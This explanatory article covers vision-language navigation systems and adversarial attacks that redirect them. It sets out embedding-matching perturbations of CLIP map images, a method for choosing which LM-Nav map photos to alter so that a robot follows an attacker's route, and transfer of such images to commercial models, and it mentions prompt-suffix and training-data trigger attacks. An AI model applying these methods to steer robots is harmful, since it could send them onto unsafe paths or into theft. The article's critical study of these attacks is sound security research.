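# Vision-language navigation systems and manipulated inputs that redirect them onto harmful paths

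## How does a robot follow a route described in words?

Vision-language navigation (VLN) is the task of using camera images to follow a route described in ordinary language. For example, a robot told to go down the hall, turn left at the printer and stop by the second door has to find the hall, the printer and the door in its camera images. Likely uses include household help, warehouse work, delivery and surveillance by drone. Most current systems rely on a vision-language model, which processes images and text together. If someone alters an image, an object, a sign or the training data, the model can give badly wrong outputs that send the robot down the wrong path. Several research groups have built such attacks, mostly in simulators, to find out how much control an attacker could gain.

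### One instruction and a graph of viewpoints

*Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) gave the task its standard form with a dataset named Room-to-Room (R2R). To follow one of its instructions, the agent (the program that makes the navigation decisions) must go upstairs, past a piano and through an archway. It must then turn right at the end of the hallway, by some pictures and a table, and wait by the moose antlers on the wall.

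The buildings are real ones from Matterport3D, a collection of 10,800 panoramas taken about 2.25 m apart in 90 buildings. Each panorama is a viewpoint, and a graph links the viewpoints a robot could move between without going through a wall. The average graph has 117 viewpoints, each with about four neighbours. At each step, the agent receives images from its current viewpoint and picks a neighbouring one to move to. The move always succeeds because the agent can't slip or bump into furniture in the simulator. The run ends when the agent chooses to stop, and it counts as a success if the agent is less than 3 m from the goal.

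An agent that passes the antlers and keeps walking has therefore failed. Anderson and colleagues treat stopping as a basic part of the task, so an attacker can ruin a run just by triggering the stop action too early.

People who followed the R2R instructions in the simulator succeeded 86.4% of the time. The first neural network that Anderson and colleagues trained succeeded 20.4% of the time, and an agent that picked a random direction and kept going succeeded 13.2% of the time. The network did much better in buildings it had trained in (38.6%) than in new ones (21.8% on the comparable validation set), so part of what it had learned was specific to the training buildings.

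A larger dataset, *Room-Across-Room* (2020), or RxR, has 126,000 instructions in English, Hindi and Telugu for 16,500 paths. Its instructions and routes are also longer, averaging 78 words and eight moves, compared with 29 words and five moves in R2R, according to *Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2024). Both datasets also have "continuous environments" versions, R2R-CE and RxR-CE, in which the agent must move through open space instead of along a graph.

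### Where the images enter

*LM-Nav* (Shah, Osiński and colleagues, 2022) combines three existing models into a navigation system. A person first drives the robot around the area. The system then builds a topological map from the recorded images and GPS readings. The map consists of places (nodes), each with stored images, and the connections between them. GPT-3, a language model, reduces the instruction to an ordered list of the landmarks named in it, such as a stop sign or a fire hydrant, which the system looks for along the way.

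The system matches those names to places using CLIP, a model trained to give matching images and texts similar embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent them). For each landmark, it compares the embedding of a short caption ("This is a photo of a…") with the embedding of the image at every node, then converts the similarities into probabilities across the map. A search then finds a route by balancing these probabilities against travel distance, and a third model drives the robot along it.

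LM-Nav uses stored images to choose the route before the robot moves, and live camera images only to get it from one node to the next. In the experiments, CLIP ran on a remote workstation, which sent the finished path to the robot wirelessly. Anyone able to change the stored images could change the route without going near the robot.

Shah and colleagues tested the system outdoors on 20 instructions, covering more than 6 km in total. They report a success rate of 85% in the text but 80% for both environments in the results table. Their planning scores average 85%, which may explain the mismatch. They attribute LM-Nav's failures to CLIP missing landmarks that are hard to recognize, such as fire hydrants. The system also discards everything in an instruction except the landmarks, so when told to drive past a dog very slowly, it keeps only the dog.

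Chen, Guhur and colleagues (2021), in *History Aware Multimodal Transformer for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, instead trained a single network, HAMT, specifically for this task. HAMT is a transformer, a network that relates every part of its input to every other part, and it has no stored map of the building. At each viewpoint, it divides the panorama into 36 views and encodes each one along with its direction. It combines these with the words of the instruction and a record of every panorama and move so far, then outputs a probability for each neighbouring viewpoint and one for stopping. HAMT reached 66% success on R2R's unseen validation buildings and 65% on the test buildings.

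HAMT's input includes the panoramas from earlier steps, so a manipulated image seen at the second step can still affect its choices at the sixth, after the agent has left the spot.

Some systems skip navigation training and ask a general model what to do. *NavGPT* (2023) prompts GPT-4 at every step with a set of navigation principles and the history of the run, and GPT-4 writes out its reasoning. *MapGPT* (2024) adds a map to the prompt. As the agent moves, the system records the places it has found and how they connect, which lets the model plan several steps ahead. *AdvNav* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) attacked versions that used GPT-4V and Qwen3-VL, which take images as well as text. The prompt therefore includes the camera views and the words on any sign in them. MapGPT performed well below models trained for navigation, and its developers ran it only in a simulator.

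### From video to motion

The newest systems take in a running video and output a direction to move in. *Robostral Navigate* (Majumdar, Sooriyarachchi et al., 2026) describes one from Mistral AI. A vision-language model with 8 billion parameters receives the instruction and all the frames so far from one ordinary colour camera. Every two seconds, it marks the point in the current frame that the robot should head for and gives the distance and the direction to face on arrival. If the target is out of view, for example because the robot has to turn round, the model gives only the distance and the turn. Ten times a second, a much smaller network uses this output and the current camera frame to produce a short path, which a controller specific to the robot turns into motor commands.

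The table shows success rates that Majumdar and colleagues collected for their own system and several competitors in simulated buildings that were new to the agents.

| System | Sensors | R2R-CE | RxR-CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaVILA (2025) | one colour camera | 54.0% | 49.3% |
| StreamVLN (2025) | one colour camera | 56.9% | 52.9% |
| Qwen-RobotNav-4B (2026) | one colour camera | 66.9% | 71.3% |
| Qwen-RobotNav-8B (2026) | depth sensing or several cameras | 72.1% | 76.5% |
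| Robostral Navigate (2026) | one colour camera | 77.4% | 75.1% |

This fast progress has been in choosing where to go. In the Robostral tests, the simulator's own pathfinder moved the agent from one chosen point to the next, so the scores leave out most of the driving. The developers also ran the same model on two quite different robots, but they give no success rate for either.

Robot trials that report success rates show less impressive results. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation*, tested representative systems on a physical robot in ten scenes. A system that goes directly from colour images to actions succeeded 61% of the time in simulation and 22% on the robot. One that first picks a waypoint and leaves the driving to a separate controller reached 51% on the robot. These results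 are for particular configurations, and the 2026 systems in the table might do better. Still, a robot that fails on 78% of its runs without interference is a poor test bed for attacks, because its failures under attack mean little until they are compared with that baseline.

### Scoring a path

Suppose a corridor has four viewpoints, A, B, C and D, each 2 m from the next. The instruction describes the route A–B–C–D, which is 6 m long. A side room opens off the corridor at B, with viewpoint X 2 m inside it and Y 2 m further in. The agent walks from A to B, detours to X, returns to B, continues to C and stops.

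Navigation error is the distance between the stopping point and the goal, here 2 m. A run succeeds if the error is within 3 m, as it is here, and the success rate is the share of all runs that succeed. Success weighted by path length (SPL) also accounts for the detour. A failed run scores zero. A successful run scores the shortest distance to the goal divided by the distance the agent walked, or by the shortest distance itself if that is longer. Here the shortest distance is 6 m and the agent walked 8 m, so its SPL is 6/8, or 0.75.

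None of these measures looks at the route itself. Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*, proposed one that does, normalized dynamic time warping (nDTW). It pairs the points of the agent's path with the points of the instructed path, in order and leaving none out, so that the sum of the distances between partners is as small as possible. In the corridor, X has to pair with B, which costs 2 m, and D has to pair with C, another 2 m. Everything else matches exactly, so the sum is 4 m. The score is then

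nDTW = exp(−sum / (points on the instructed path × success distance)) = exp(−4 / (4 × 3)) ≈ 0.72

A perfect match has an nDTW score of 1. To check the measure, Ilharco and colleagues asked people to rank sets of paths by how much they would like a robot to take each one instead of a given path. nDTW matched these rankings better than navigation error did in 254 sets and worse in 9.

Definitions vary slightly between papers. For example, Anderson and colleagues measure navigation error along the graph, while Li and colleagues describe it as straight-line distance, which can be much shorter when a wall separates the robot from its goal.

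### What counts as a successful attack

A perturbation is a deliberate change to an input, meant to alter a model's output, such as a faint pattern across a camera image or a new texture on a chair. An attack can cause disruption, where the agent fails to reach its goal, no matter where it ends up, or redirection, where it reaches a place or follows a path that the attacker chose.

Success rate does not distinguish disrupting a robot from redirecting it to a place the attacker chose. Suppose an attacker wants the robot in the corridor to go to Y. In one run the perturbed agent stops at B, 4 m short of D, and in another it walks to Y, 8 m from D. Both runs are failures with an SPL of zero, but the attacker got what they wanted only in the second. An agent that turns round and stops at the far end of the building has also only been disrupted, because nobody chose that destination. Scoring the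 same run a second time, with the attacker's route as the reference, shows the difference. Measured against A–B–X–Y, the agent that reached Y has a navigation error of zero, and the one that stopped at B has an error of 4 m. Yang and colleagues score their attacks both ways.

Many papers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed under the paper's own definition. Li and colleagues count an attempt as successful if the agent completes the instruction with clean images but fails with perturbed ones. Their rate measures disruption, so a high value would not show that anyone could steer the robot.

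Attacks also differ in what the attacker needs. A white-box attack uses the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and gradients, which show how a small change in the input would shift the output. A black-box attack uses neither, but a white-box attack can still be easier to carry out. In *Malicious Path Manipulations via Exploitation of Representation Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language Navigation Systems*, Islam, Salman and colleagues (2024) mounted a white-box attack on LM-Nav, and the model they needed was CLIP, which is widely available. The black-box attack by Li and colleagues requires repeatedly feeding altered images into the agent and reading the probability of every possible action and the final navigation scores, which few outsiders could do to a robot working in a hospital.

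Access to the model is therefore a separate matter from access to the place where the change goes in, and the table lists both.

| Where the attacker acts | What the attacker must reach | What the attacker must have of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Stored map | The image files in the robot's map | CLIP's weights and gradients, in the attack by Islam and colleagues |
| Camera stream | The robot's software, or the lens itself if the attacker uses a transparent film | Repeated queries with action probabilities and final scores, in the attack by Li and colleagues |
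| Objects in the scene | The surface of something the robot will pass | HAMT's weights and a 3D model of the building, in the attack by Yang and colleagues |
| Visible text | A spot within the camera's view | Nothing in order to put up a sign, though trying out wordings on the model may help |
| Instruction channel | The text on its way from the user to the model | Depends on the attack; Islam and colleagues cite one that adds a suffix to the prompt of a language-model navigator |
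| Training data | A part in the training, for instance as one of several parties who jointly train a shared model | Control of what one party contributes; Yang and colleagues cite an attack in which the trained agent follows visual triggers and disregards its instruction |

Someone who has already broken into the robot's software may have easier ways to misdirect it, such as changing the destination, than computing a noise pattern. An attacker who uses an altered object or a printed sign doesn't need to break in at the moment of attack and only has to leave it where the robot will pass.

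## Why can two images that look the same mean different things to the model?

To misdirect LM-Nav through its map, an attacker has to make CLIP treat a photo of one place as a photo of something else, while the photo still looks normal to people. This is possible because CLIP compares embeddings, and a change that people can barely see may move an image's embedding a long way if the change was computed to do so.

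### How CLIP compares an image with a phrase

OpenAI trained CLIP on a web-scale collection of images and text. The model has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into an embedding. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how CLIP is trained, a method called contrastive training. Each batch contains N images and their N captions, which make N × N possible pairs, of which only N are correct. Training adjusts both encoders so that the embeddings of correct pairs become more similar and those of all other pairs less similar.

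The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, if one pictures them as arrows. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. CLIP scales every embedding to a length of 1, so the cosine is just the sum of the products of their matching entries, written x · y. For an image with embedding xᵢ and a caption with embedding yᵢ, training reduces the loss

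−log [ exp(xᵢ · yᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ · yⱼ / τ) ]

The fraction is the probability CLIP gives to the correct caption out of all the captions in the batch. A second loss uses the probability of the correct image for each caption, out of all the images in the batch.

The temperature τ controls how much small differences in cosine affect the probabilities, and its value in CLIP after training is 1/100. Suppose a photo has a cosine of 0.28 with "stop sign" and 0.23 with "fire hydrant". Dividing by τ turns the difference of 0.05 into 5, and e⁵ is about 148, so CLIP gives "stop sign" a probability of 99.3%. An attacker who can shift the cosines by a few hundredths can reverse that result.

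### Captions are far from the images they describe

A photo of a stop sign and the words "stop sign" have quite different embeddings. *CLIPScore* (2021), which proposed using CLIP to grade image captions, never found a negative cosine between an image and a caption. The values ranged from about zero to about 0.4, according to a passage that *Faster Diffusion* (2023) quotes.

CLIP's embeddings of two unrelated photos tend to be more similar than its embeddings of a photo and its own caption. Liang and colleagues used CLIP's image encoder to compare every possible pair among 5,000 photos, and found an average cosine of 0.47 and a minimum of 0.05. The comparison with captions is rough, because they seem to have taken these embeddings just before the step that puts images and texts into their shared space. In the shared space itself, the centres of the image and text embeddings were 0.82 apart,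 and the greatest possible distance between two embeddings there is 2.

This separation is known as the modality gap, and researchers disagree about its cause. Liang and colleagues showed that an untrained network with random weights already squeezes its outputs into a narrow cone. Two encoders start with different cones, and Liang and colleagues argue that contrastive training then keeps those cones apart. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes the gap to contrastive training itself, since a gap remained even after a simulation removed the other suggested causes. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) still describes the gap as pronounced in models built like CLIP, and *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes that attempts to narrow it after training may make the model perform worse.

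Because of the gap, a navigation system gives a genuine photo of a fire hydrant only a modest score for "fire hydrant". The system chooses that photo because the others score even lower. An altered image that scored well above the usual range would outrank the photos of every real hydrant on the map.

### Matching one embedding to another

Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, developed the method that Islam and colleagues later used on LM-Nav. It starts with an ordinary image x₀ and a target, which can be another image or a text. The aim is to find a change Δx that gives the altered image the target's embedding. The loss measures how far off it still is:

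L = ½‖f(x₀ + Δx) − f(target)‖²

Here f is the encoder, and the double bars stand for the length of the difference between the two embeddings. L is zero if the embeddings are identical.

The gradient of L shows whether slightly raising each colour value of each pixel would move the embedding closer to the target or further away, and by how much. The attacker shifts all the values a little in the direction that brings the embedding closer, recomputes the gradient and repeats this thousands of times. Developers train neural networks in much the same way, except that they adjust the weights instead of the image.

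The loss has no term that keeps Δx small. Salman and colleagues found that the average pixel change grew during optimization but stayed very small, because the encoder is so sensitive to changes along the gradient. The method also doesn't depend on how the embedding is used, so a classifier, a caption generator and a route planner that share the encoder would all receive the wrong embedding.

Islam and colleagues aimed for a cosine similarity of 0.75 when they matched map images to the names of landmarks. That is nearly twice the top of the range that *CLIPScore* reported for real images and captions. The exact ratio is uncertain because LM-Nav uses a larger version of CLIP, which *CLIPScore* warned might have a different range. Still, an image that matches a phrase this well is probably unlike any real photo, and someone who checked the similarity scores might notice it. The attacker could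 avoid this by stopping as soon as the altered image scores higher than the real ones.

### How tiny changes add up

The version of CLIP that Salman and colleagues studied takes in 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. We can see why this matters with a hypothetical, much simpler model that multiplies each number by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results to get a score. An attacker may change each colour value by one brightness level out of 255.

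If the attacker raises the values with positive weights and lowers the ones with negative weights, all the changes push the score the same way:

150,528 × 0.001 × 1/255 ≈ 0.59

If each value goes up or down at random instead, most of the changes cancel out. The typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of values:

√150,528 × 0.001 × 1/255 ≈ 0.0015

Both patterns change every value by the same amount, but one has 388 times the effect of the other. This is why random camera noise can be harmless even when a computed pattern of the same strength is harmful.

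Salman and colleagues found that CLIP behaves rather like a simple sum for small changes to an image. They used the Jacobian, a table of 1,024 rows and 150,528 columns that gives the effect of each colour value on each number in the embedding. For the image they analysed, the changes predicted from it agreed well with those they measured. The embedding also changed roughly linearly as they moved in a straight line from an original image to its altered version. Steps in the directions found by embedding matching moved the embedding about a hundred times as far as random steps of the same length, a difference of the same kind as in the simple model.

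The shape of the Jacobian also explains the reverse problem, in which very different images share an embedding. An image has 150,528 pixel values and its embedding has only 1,024 numbers, so at any given image there are at least 149,504 independent directions in which a small step leaves the embedding almost unchanged. Many such steps can change the picture completely while keeping the embedding. Salman and colleagues call a set of images with the same embedding an equivalence class, hence the "equivalence structures" in their title.

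### What the experiments showed

Salman and colleagues altered pictures of cats so that a classifier labeled them as a dog, a tiger, a racing car, a panda and a zebra. In another example, altered images of a church, some golf carts and a flower pot all received nearly the same embedding as a photo of a boy holding a fish. The classifier was an unmodified ImageBind, which builds on an openly released version of CLIP. They also showed examples with several other image encoders, including BEiT and Swin, which have no text encoder attached, so the modality gap can't be the root of the problem. The paper shows that such images exist for a range of models, but it gives no success rate, so it's unclear how often the method fails.

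In *Unaligning Everything*, Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) altered an image to match each of 992 toxic comments, which were one to three tokens (words or parts of words) long. ImageBind then chose the intended comment over the others every time. In a separate set of examples closer to navigation, they made ImageBind recognize web photos of a stop sign, a junction, a bridge, a building and a tunnel all as "speed limit 70".

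The 100% rate is limited evidence because Salman and colleagues used the same model to create the images and to judge them, and because the competing answers were other toxic comments, none of which described the picture. On a robot's map, a manipulated image would have to compete with real photos of the landmark, which is harder.

### How visible are the changes?

Islam and colleagues compared original and altered map images using two standard measures. The structural similarity index (SSIM) looks at whether the structure of the picture has survived, and 1 means a perfect match. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends on the size of the pixel changes. One squares all the changes, averages them and takes the square root, which gives a typical change r in brightness levels. Then

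PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(255 / r)

in decibels, so a higher value means a smaller change. For 40.45 dB, r is 255 / 10^(40.45/20), or about 2.4 levels out of 255. The table gives the same conversion for the other results.

| Altered images | Target | PSNR | Typical change (levels out of 255) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM-Nav map images, Islam and colleagues | Another image | 42.86 dB | 1.8 | 0.975 |
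| LM-Nav map images, Islam and colleagues | A landmark's name | 40.45 dB | 2.4 | 0.962 |
| Photos from two public collections, Salman and colleagues | A toxic comment | 43–47 dB | 1.1–1.8 | 0.980–0.985 |

Islam and colleagues had to change an image more to match a name than to match another image, even though they aimed for a much closer match with images (a cosine similarity of 0.95). The modality gap is a likely reason, since a text embedding lies further from the original image's embedding than another image's embedding does.

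Even when the typical change is two levels, a few changes can be much larger. In *Unaligning Everything*, the largest change in an image averaged 0.09 for one-token comments and 0.03 for three-token comments, or about 23 and 8 levels if colour values run from 0 to 1. Both research groups describe the altered images as visually indistinguishable from the originals, citing printed examples and measurements of the typical and largest changes. Neither measurement shows whether people would notice the changes, especially in smooth areas such as sky or a painted wall.

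### Do newer encoders have the same weakness?

Embedding matching also works on models more recent than CLIP, which dates from 2021. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked four open vision-language models that answer in text. They computed the changes to each image using only the image encoder, which holds between 1.6% and 18% of each model's parameters, and then asked the full model to describe the altered image. On one model, this computation took about 100 seconds per image, while using the whole model had produced no result after 20 minutes.

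One test used 1,000 random pairs of unrelated photos. The goal was to make the model describe the first photo as if it were the second. In a separate test, the goal was only to push the image's embedding away from where it started. Another language model compared the descriptions. In these results, no colour value could change by more than 5% of the full range, or about 13 levels.

| Model | Description fits the chosen target | Description no longer fits the original |
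|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 93.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2% | 93.7% |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.2% | 99.8% |

Making a model produce a wrong output was far easier than making it produce a chosen one, which an attacker would need to redirect a robot rather than just disrupt it. Allowing larger changes to the image helped more with some models than others. When the limit was raised to 51 levels, the share of outputs that matched the target rose from 9.2% to 25% for Qwen. It rose less for FastVLM and Granite, to 29.5% and 46%, and stayed below 2% for Phi. Zini and colleagues don't establish why the attack rarely worked on Phi, and their method may just suit it badly.

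All of this requires the weights of the image encoder, which the companies behind the leading commercial models don't publish. In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) instead matched embeddings on several open encoders at once, hoping the altered image would fool other models too. Their strongest version used five encoders, three of which were CLIP models. They counted an attempt as successful if a language model rated the similarity between the captions of the altered and target images at least 0.5 out of 1.

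This worked on about 37% of image pairs for GPT-6.1 Sol, 51% for Gemini 4 Argon and 72% for Claude Opus 5.5. It worked on 84% for an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, a model family that Li and colleagues also used in their attacks on navigation agents. A network that Shahgir and colleagues trained to produce a good starting pattern raised these rates. Without it, the rates for the three commercial models were 3 to 5 percentage points lower. The network can also create altered images on its own, with roughly a hundredth of the usual computation. Used this way, it succeeded 55% of the time on average against six open models.

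The attack needs fairly strong changes to the image, though. Shahgir and colleagues let each colour value change by up to 16 levels, and when they halved that limit, one method's success rate on the open models fell from about 62% to 23%. Success rates were also lower on a second photo collection, at 17%, 36% and 50% for the three commercial models. Like Zini and colleagues, they altered image files directly and scored captions of single photos. A robot's camera images may be different enough to lower the rates further.

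Even edits that aren't designed to mislead a model can change an image's embedding. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Meta with nine kinds of ordinary edits, such as JPEG compression and changes in brightness or contrast, and found that the models were generally not robust. This doesn't show whether an attacker could choose the resulting embedding, but it does mean that a robot's map can become less reliable without an attacker.

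### Competing explanations and what they imply for a cure

The embeddings carry some meaning, because LM-Nav found most of its landmarks, such as stop signs and fire hydrants, by comparing photos with captions. Islam and colleagues therefore can't be literally right when they attribute the vulnerability to a "lack of semantic meaning of the underlying embedding space". The attack also depends on that meaning, because an embedding close to "fire hydrant" misleads the planner only if such embeddings are usually reliable.

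The embeddings of ordinary photos reflect what is in them, but this isn't guaranteed for every image someone could construct. Salman and colleagues make a similar point when they try to reconcile their results with the models' high benchmark scores. Even the largest dataset covers only a tiny part of the space of possible images, so a model can do well on all of it and still fail on images very close to those it contains. This describes the problem accurately but does little to explain it. They suggest that the cause may be that transformers can give two images similar embeddings without the images being aligned with each other. If so, the fix would be to add a component sensitive to alignment, which they had not yet tested.

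Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued instead, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015), that neural networks are vulnerable because they respond almost linearly to a great many inputs, such as the 150,528 colour values in the example. The measurements by Salman and colleagues fit this explanation well. If it is right, better captions or more training photos would not be enough. The model would have to respond less linearly, or be trained on perturbed images so that it learns to resist them.

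*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) argues that images contain faint patterns that people don't perceive but that help predict what is in the picture. A model trained only for accuracy will use them, so an attacker can make it mistake a wall for a hydrant by adding a hydrant's faint patterns to the photo. As evidence, Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier on images whose labels matched only the faint patterns and looked wrong to people. It still did much better than chance on normal photos. If they are right, a fix has to stop the model from relying on these patterns, which will probably reduce its accuracy somewhat because the patterns are useful.

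These two explanations are compatible, since near-linearity explains how small changes add up and the faint patterns explain what those changes consist of. If either is right, an image altered to fool one model will often fool another, because models trained on similar data should learn similar weights or patterns. Shahgir and colleagues found that images prepared on CLIP could lead GPT-6.1 Sol to make the intended mistake, which would be unlikely if embeddings were arbitrary for images unlike ordinary photos. But some of the weakness seems specific to each encoder. When Shahgir and colleagues made their pattern-generating network four times larger, it fitted the open encoders more closely but fooled other models slightly less often.

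Training on perturbed images is the only remedy that both explanations support. Researchers have trained some encoders this way, but this training is difficult to add to a finished system. *Dithering Defense* (2026) gives the example of PaliGemma, a vision-language model that uses an existing image encoder, SigLIP, with its weights frozen. Changing the encoder would mean retraining the whole model, because the language part was trained to work with SigLIP's current embeddings.

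## How does a changed map image become a changed route?

LM-Nav chooses a route by weighing CLIP's score for each photo against the driving distance and the scores for the other landmarks in the instruction. Making CLIP mistake a photo of a lawn for a fire hydrant therefore doesn't by itself send the robot to the lawn. An attacker has to change the right scores enough that a different route ranks highest. Islam and colleagues tried this on the two maps used in LM-Nav's own tests.

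### How LM-Nav searches its map

The network that drives the robot, ViNG, also helps to build the map. Given two photos, it estimates how many time steps the robot would need to get from one place to the other. LM-Nav connects two places if the robot photographed them within a second or two of each other. It also connects them if ViNG's estimate is less than 80 time steps (about 20 m) and their GPS positions are within 100 m of each other. LM-Nav checks GPS because ViNG may give a low estimate for photos of two blank walls that are hundreds of metres apart. It then uses ViNG's estimate as the length of the connection.

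Shah and colleagues define the best route as the one most likely to pass the landmarks in the right order and be drivable. They assume every time step carries the same small risk of failure, so a longer route is less likely to work. Taking logarithms turns the product of these probabilities into a sum, so a route's total is the sum of its landmark scores minus α times its length, where α is a constant.

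There are far too many routes to check one by one. The search instead fills in a table, Q(i, v), with the best total for any route that has passed the first i landmarks and ends at place v. In the version that Islam and colleagues give,

Q(i, v) = max [ Q(i − 1, v) + P(v | landmark i), max over neighbours w of Q(i, w) − α · D(v, w) ]

P(v | landmark i) is the score for how well place v matches landmark i, and D(v, w) is the length of the connection between v and w. The formula takes the better of two options. Either the robot is already at v and counts it as landmark i, or it found landmark i earlier and drives to v from a neighbouring place w. Before any landmarks, Q(0, v) is the distance penalty for the shortest route from the start to v. After the last landmark, the search picks the place with the highest total as the destination and works backwards to recover the route.

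The destination is therefore the place with the highest total. A single place may also count for several landmarks in a row, since the formula doesn't require the robot to move after finding each one.

Both papers are inconsistent about what the search adds up. Shah and colleagues derive a sum of log P, but their pseudocode adds a CLIP score. Islam and colleagues write P in their description of the search and later describe a sum of cosine similarities. Log P and cosine similarity lead to the same routes, given a suitable α, because LM-Nav calculates P with the kind of formula CLIP uses in training. Log P is therefore the cosine similarity multiplied by a scaling factor, minus a number that is the same for every place and so doesn't affect how places compare.

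If a route's score adds P itself rather than log P, a terrible match lowers the score by at most one point compared with a perfect match, because P lies between 0 and 1. A good match for one landmark can then make up for a terrible match for another. With log P, the score keeps falling as the match gets worse.

The travel cost corrects many of CLIP's mistakes. Shah and colleagues removed it, so that the planner went to the best-scoring photo for each landmark. They counted a plan as successful if it matched the user's intended path or if the chosen photos showed the right landmarks. Without the travel cost, the success rate fell from 90% to 60% on the small map and from 80% to 20% on the large one. In one example, the simpler planner was looking for a blue dumpster and chose a photo of a blue truck and an orange trailer, while the full search found a real dumpster.

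The penalty for longer routes also hinders an attacker, because a fake landmark far from the robot's normal route has to score high enough to outweigh it.

### A map with three places

Suppose the robot starts at S, which is next to both A and M. Each connection has a length of 1 and α is 0.1, so every move has a penalty of 0.1. The instruction names one landmark, a fire hydrant, which is at A. The scores for "fire hydrant" are 0.8 at A, 0.1 at M and 0.1 at S.

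If the robot drives to A and stops, its total is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.70. Staying at S gives 0.10 and driving to M gives 0.00, so the robot goes to A.

An attacker who wants the robot to go to M alters the photo stored there until its score is 0.75. This raises M's total to 0.65, still below A's 0.70, so the robot goes to the real hydrant as before. If the attacker also alters the photo at A so that its score drops to 0.3, A's total falls to 0.20 and the robot goes to M.

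These scores can change independently, as cosine similarities can. If they were probabilities that added up to 1 across the map, raising M would automatically lower A.

### Choosing which photos to alter

An attacker using Islam and colleagues' method needs the instruction, the robot's starting place and a target place of the attacker's choice. The landmark list is easy to predict from the instruction, since GPT-3 extracted every landmark correctly from the 20 instructions that Shah and colleagues tested.

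The method first finds the shortest path from the start to the target. Along this path, it looks for places that come in the right order and whose photos already somewhat resemble the landmarks. The target has to stand in for the last landmark, even if the two look little alike. Photos that already bear some resemblance need less changing and end up with higher scores.

The method then alters each chosen photo to move its embedding towards that of the landmark's name, using Salman and colleagues' embedding matching. If another place on the map still scores higher for that landmark, the method also alters that place's photo, moving its embedding towards that of the photo on the map that matches the landmark least. The connections between places do not change.

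On the large map, Islam and colleagues redirected the routes for two different instructions to the same target. One instruction named a building with a red-black wall, a fire hydrant, a grove, a manhole cover and a trailer. The other named a white building, a white truck, a square with a large tree and a stop sign.

The number of altered photos is described as minimal but isn't reported for any route. Real photos usually have a cosine similarity far below 0.75, the level intended for the altered photos. If the altered photos reached that level, there should have been few competing photos to suppress, and the main ones would have been other altered photos.

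### Why the robot can stop short of the target

Now add the attacker's target, T, on the far side of M. The instruction also gets a second landmark, for which T scores 0.58 after the attack and M scores 0.50. The photos at M and A remain as the attacker left them. These are the two best routes:

| Route | Landmark 1 | Landmark 2 | Travel cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S–M | 0.75 at M | 0.50 at M | 0.10 | 1.15 |
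| S–M–T | 0.75 at M | 0.58 at T | 0.20 | 1.13 |

The robot stops at M, even though T is the better match for the second landmark. M has accumulated the scores for both landmarks, and T's advantage of 0.08 is smaller than the 0.10 penalty for the extra move. Islam and colleagues' method wouldn't correct this, because it lowers the scores only of places that score higher than the chosen one.

The result also depends on the version of the search. With log P and the same α, the robot would continue to T, because log(0.58/0.50) is about 0.15, which is more than the penalty for the move.

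Islam and colleagues saw this kind of failure in some cases, when the photos they had altered for earlier landmarks scored so high that those places had higher totals than the target. They blame the way LM-Nav adds up scores, but their own attack may have contributed. CLIP's text embeddings tend to lie close together, and LM-Nav's captions all begin with the same words, so a photo altered to match "fire hydrant" has probably moved closer to "stop sign" as well. If so, each fake landmark makes the planner more likely to stop early. Islam and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

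### What the experiments found

The large map has 278 places and the small one has 241. Each place has a front and a rear photo. Islam and colleagues used 10 routes on each map, with varying numbers of landmarks. They altered the map separately for each route and then ran LM-Nav's search on the altered map.

| Result | What it measures | Large map | Small map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route changed | Share of routes that end at a different place than intended | 100% | 100% |
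| Landmarks matched | Share of landmarks for which LM-Nav chose the altered place | 91.7% | 79.9% |
| Path overlap | Overlap between the attacker's path and the one LM-Nav planned | 98.7% | 89.2% |
| Target reached | Share of routes that end at the attacker's target | 90% | 30% |

The 100% figure is the weakest claim, because a route counts as changed if it ends anywhere other than the intended destination. In the example, a robot that stopped at M would count as a success, although the attacker wanted it at T. The figure therefore measures disruption, and cruder changes to the same photos might have worked as well. Islam and colleagues report no comparison with changes such as random noise or blurring.

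Some routes may also have been wrong before the attack. Shah and colleagues' planning success rates were 90% on the small map and 80% on the large one, which correspond to one bad plan and two. If Islam and colleagues used the same instructions and took "intended" to mean what the user wanted, those routes might have counted as changed even if no photos had been altered.

The last row shows how often the robot ended up at the attacker's chosen place, which was on 9 of the 10 routes on the large map and 3 of the 10 on the small one. But path overlap was high even on the small map, so the typical failed route there probably followed much of the attacker's path before ending somewhere else. That would be enough for an attacker who wanted the robot to pass a particular spot, such as a camera or an unsafe crossing, but much less useful to one who wanted to steal the robot at the end of the route.

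It's unclear why the attack did so much worse on the small map. LM-Nav uses the same search on both maps, so the way it adds up scores can explain why some routes missed the target, but not why the rates differ so much. Islam and colleagues appear to have used one target per map. If so, the seven failures on the small map may have a common cause, such as a target next to a place with a very high score.

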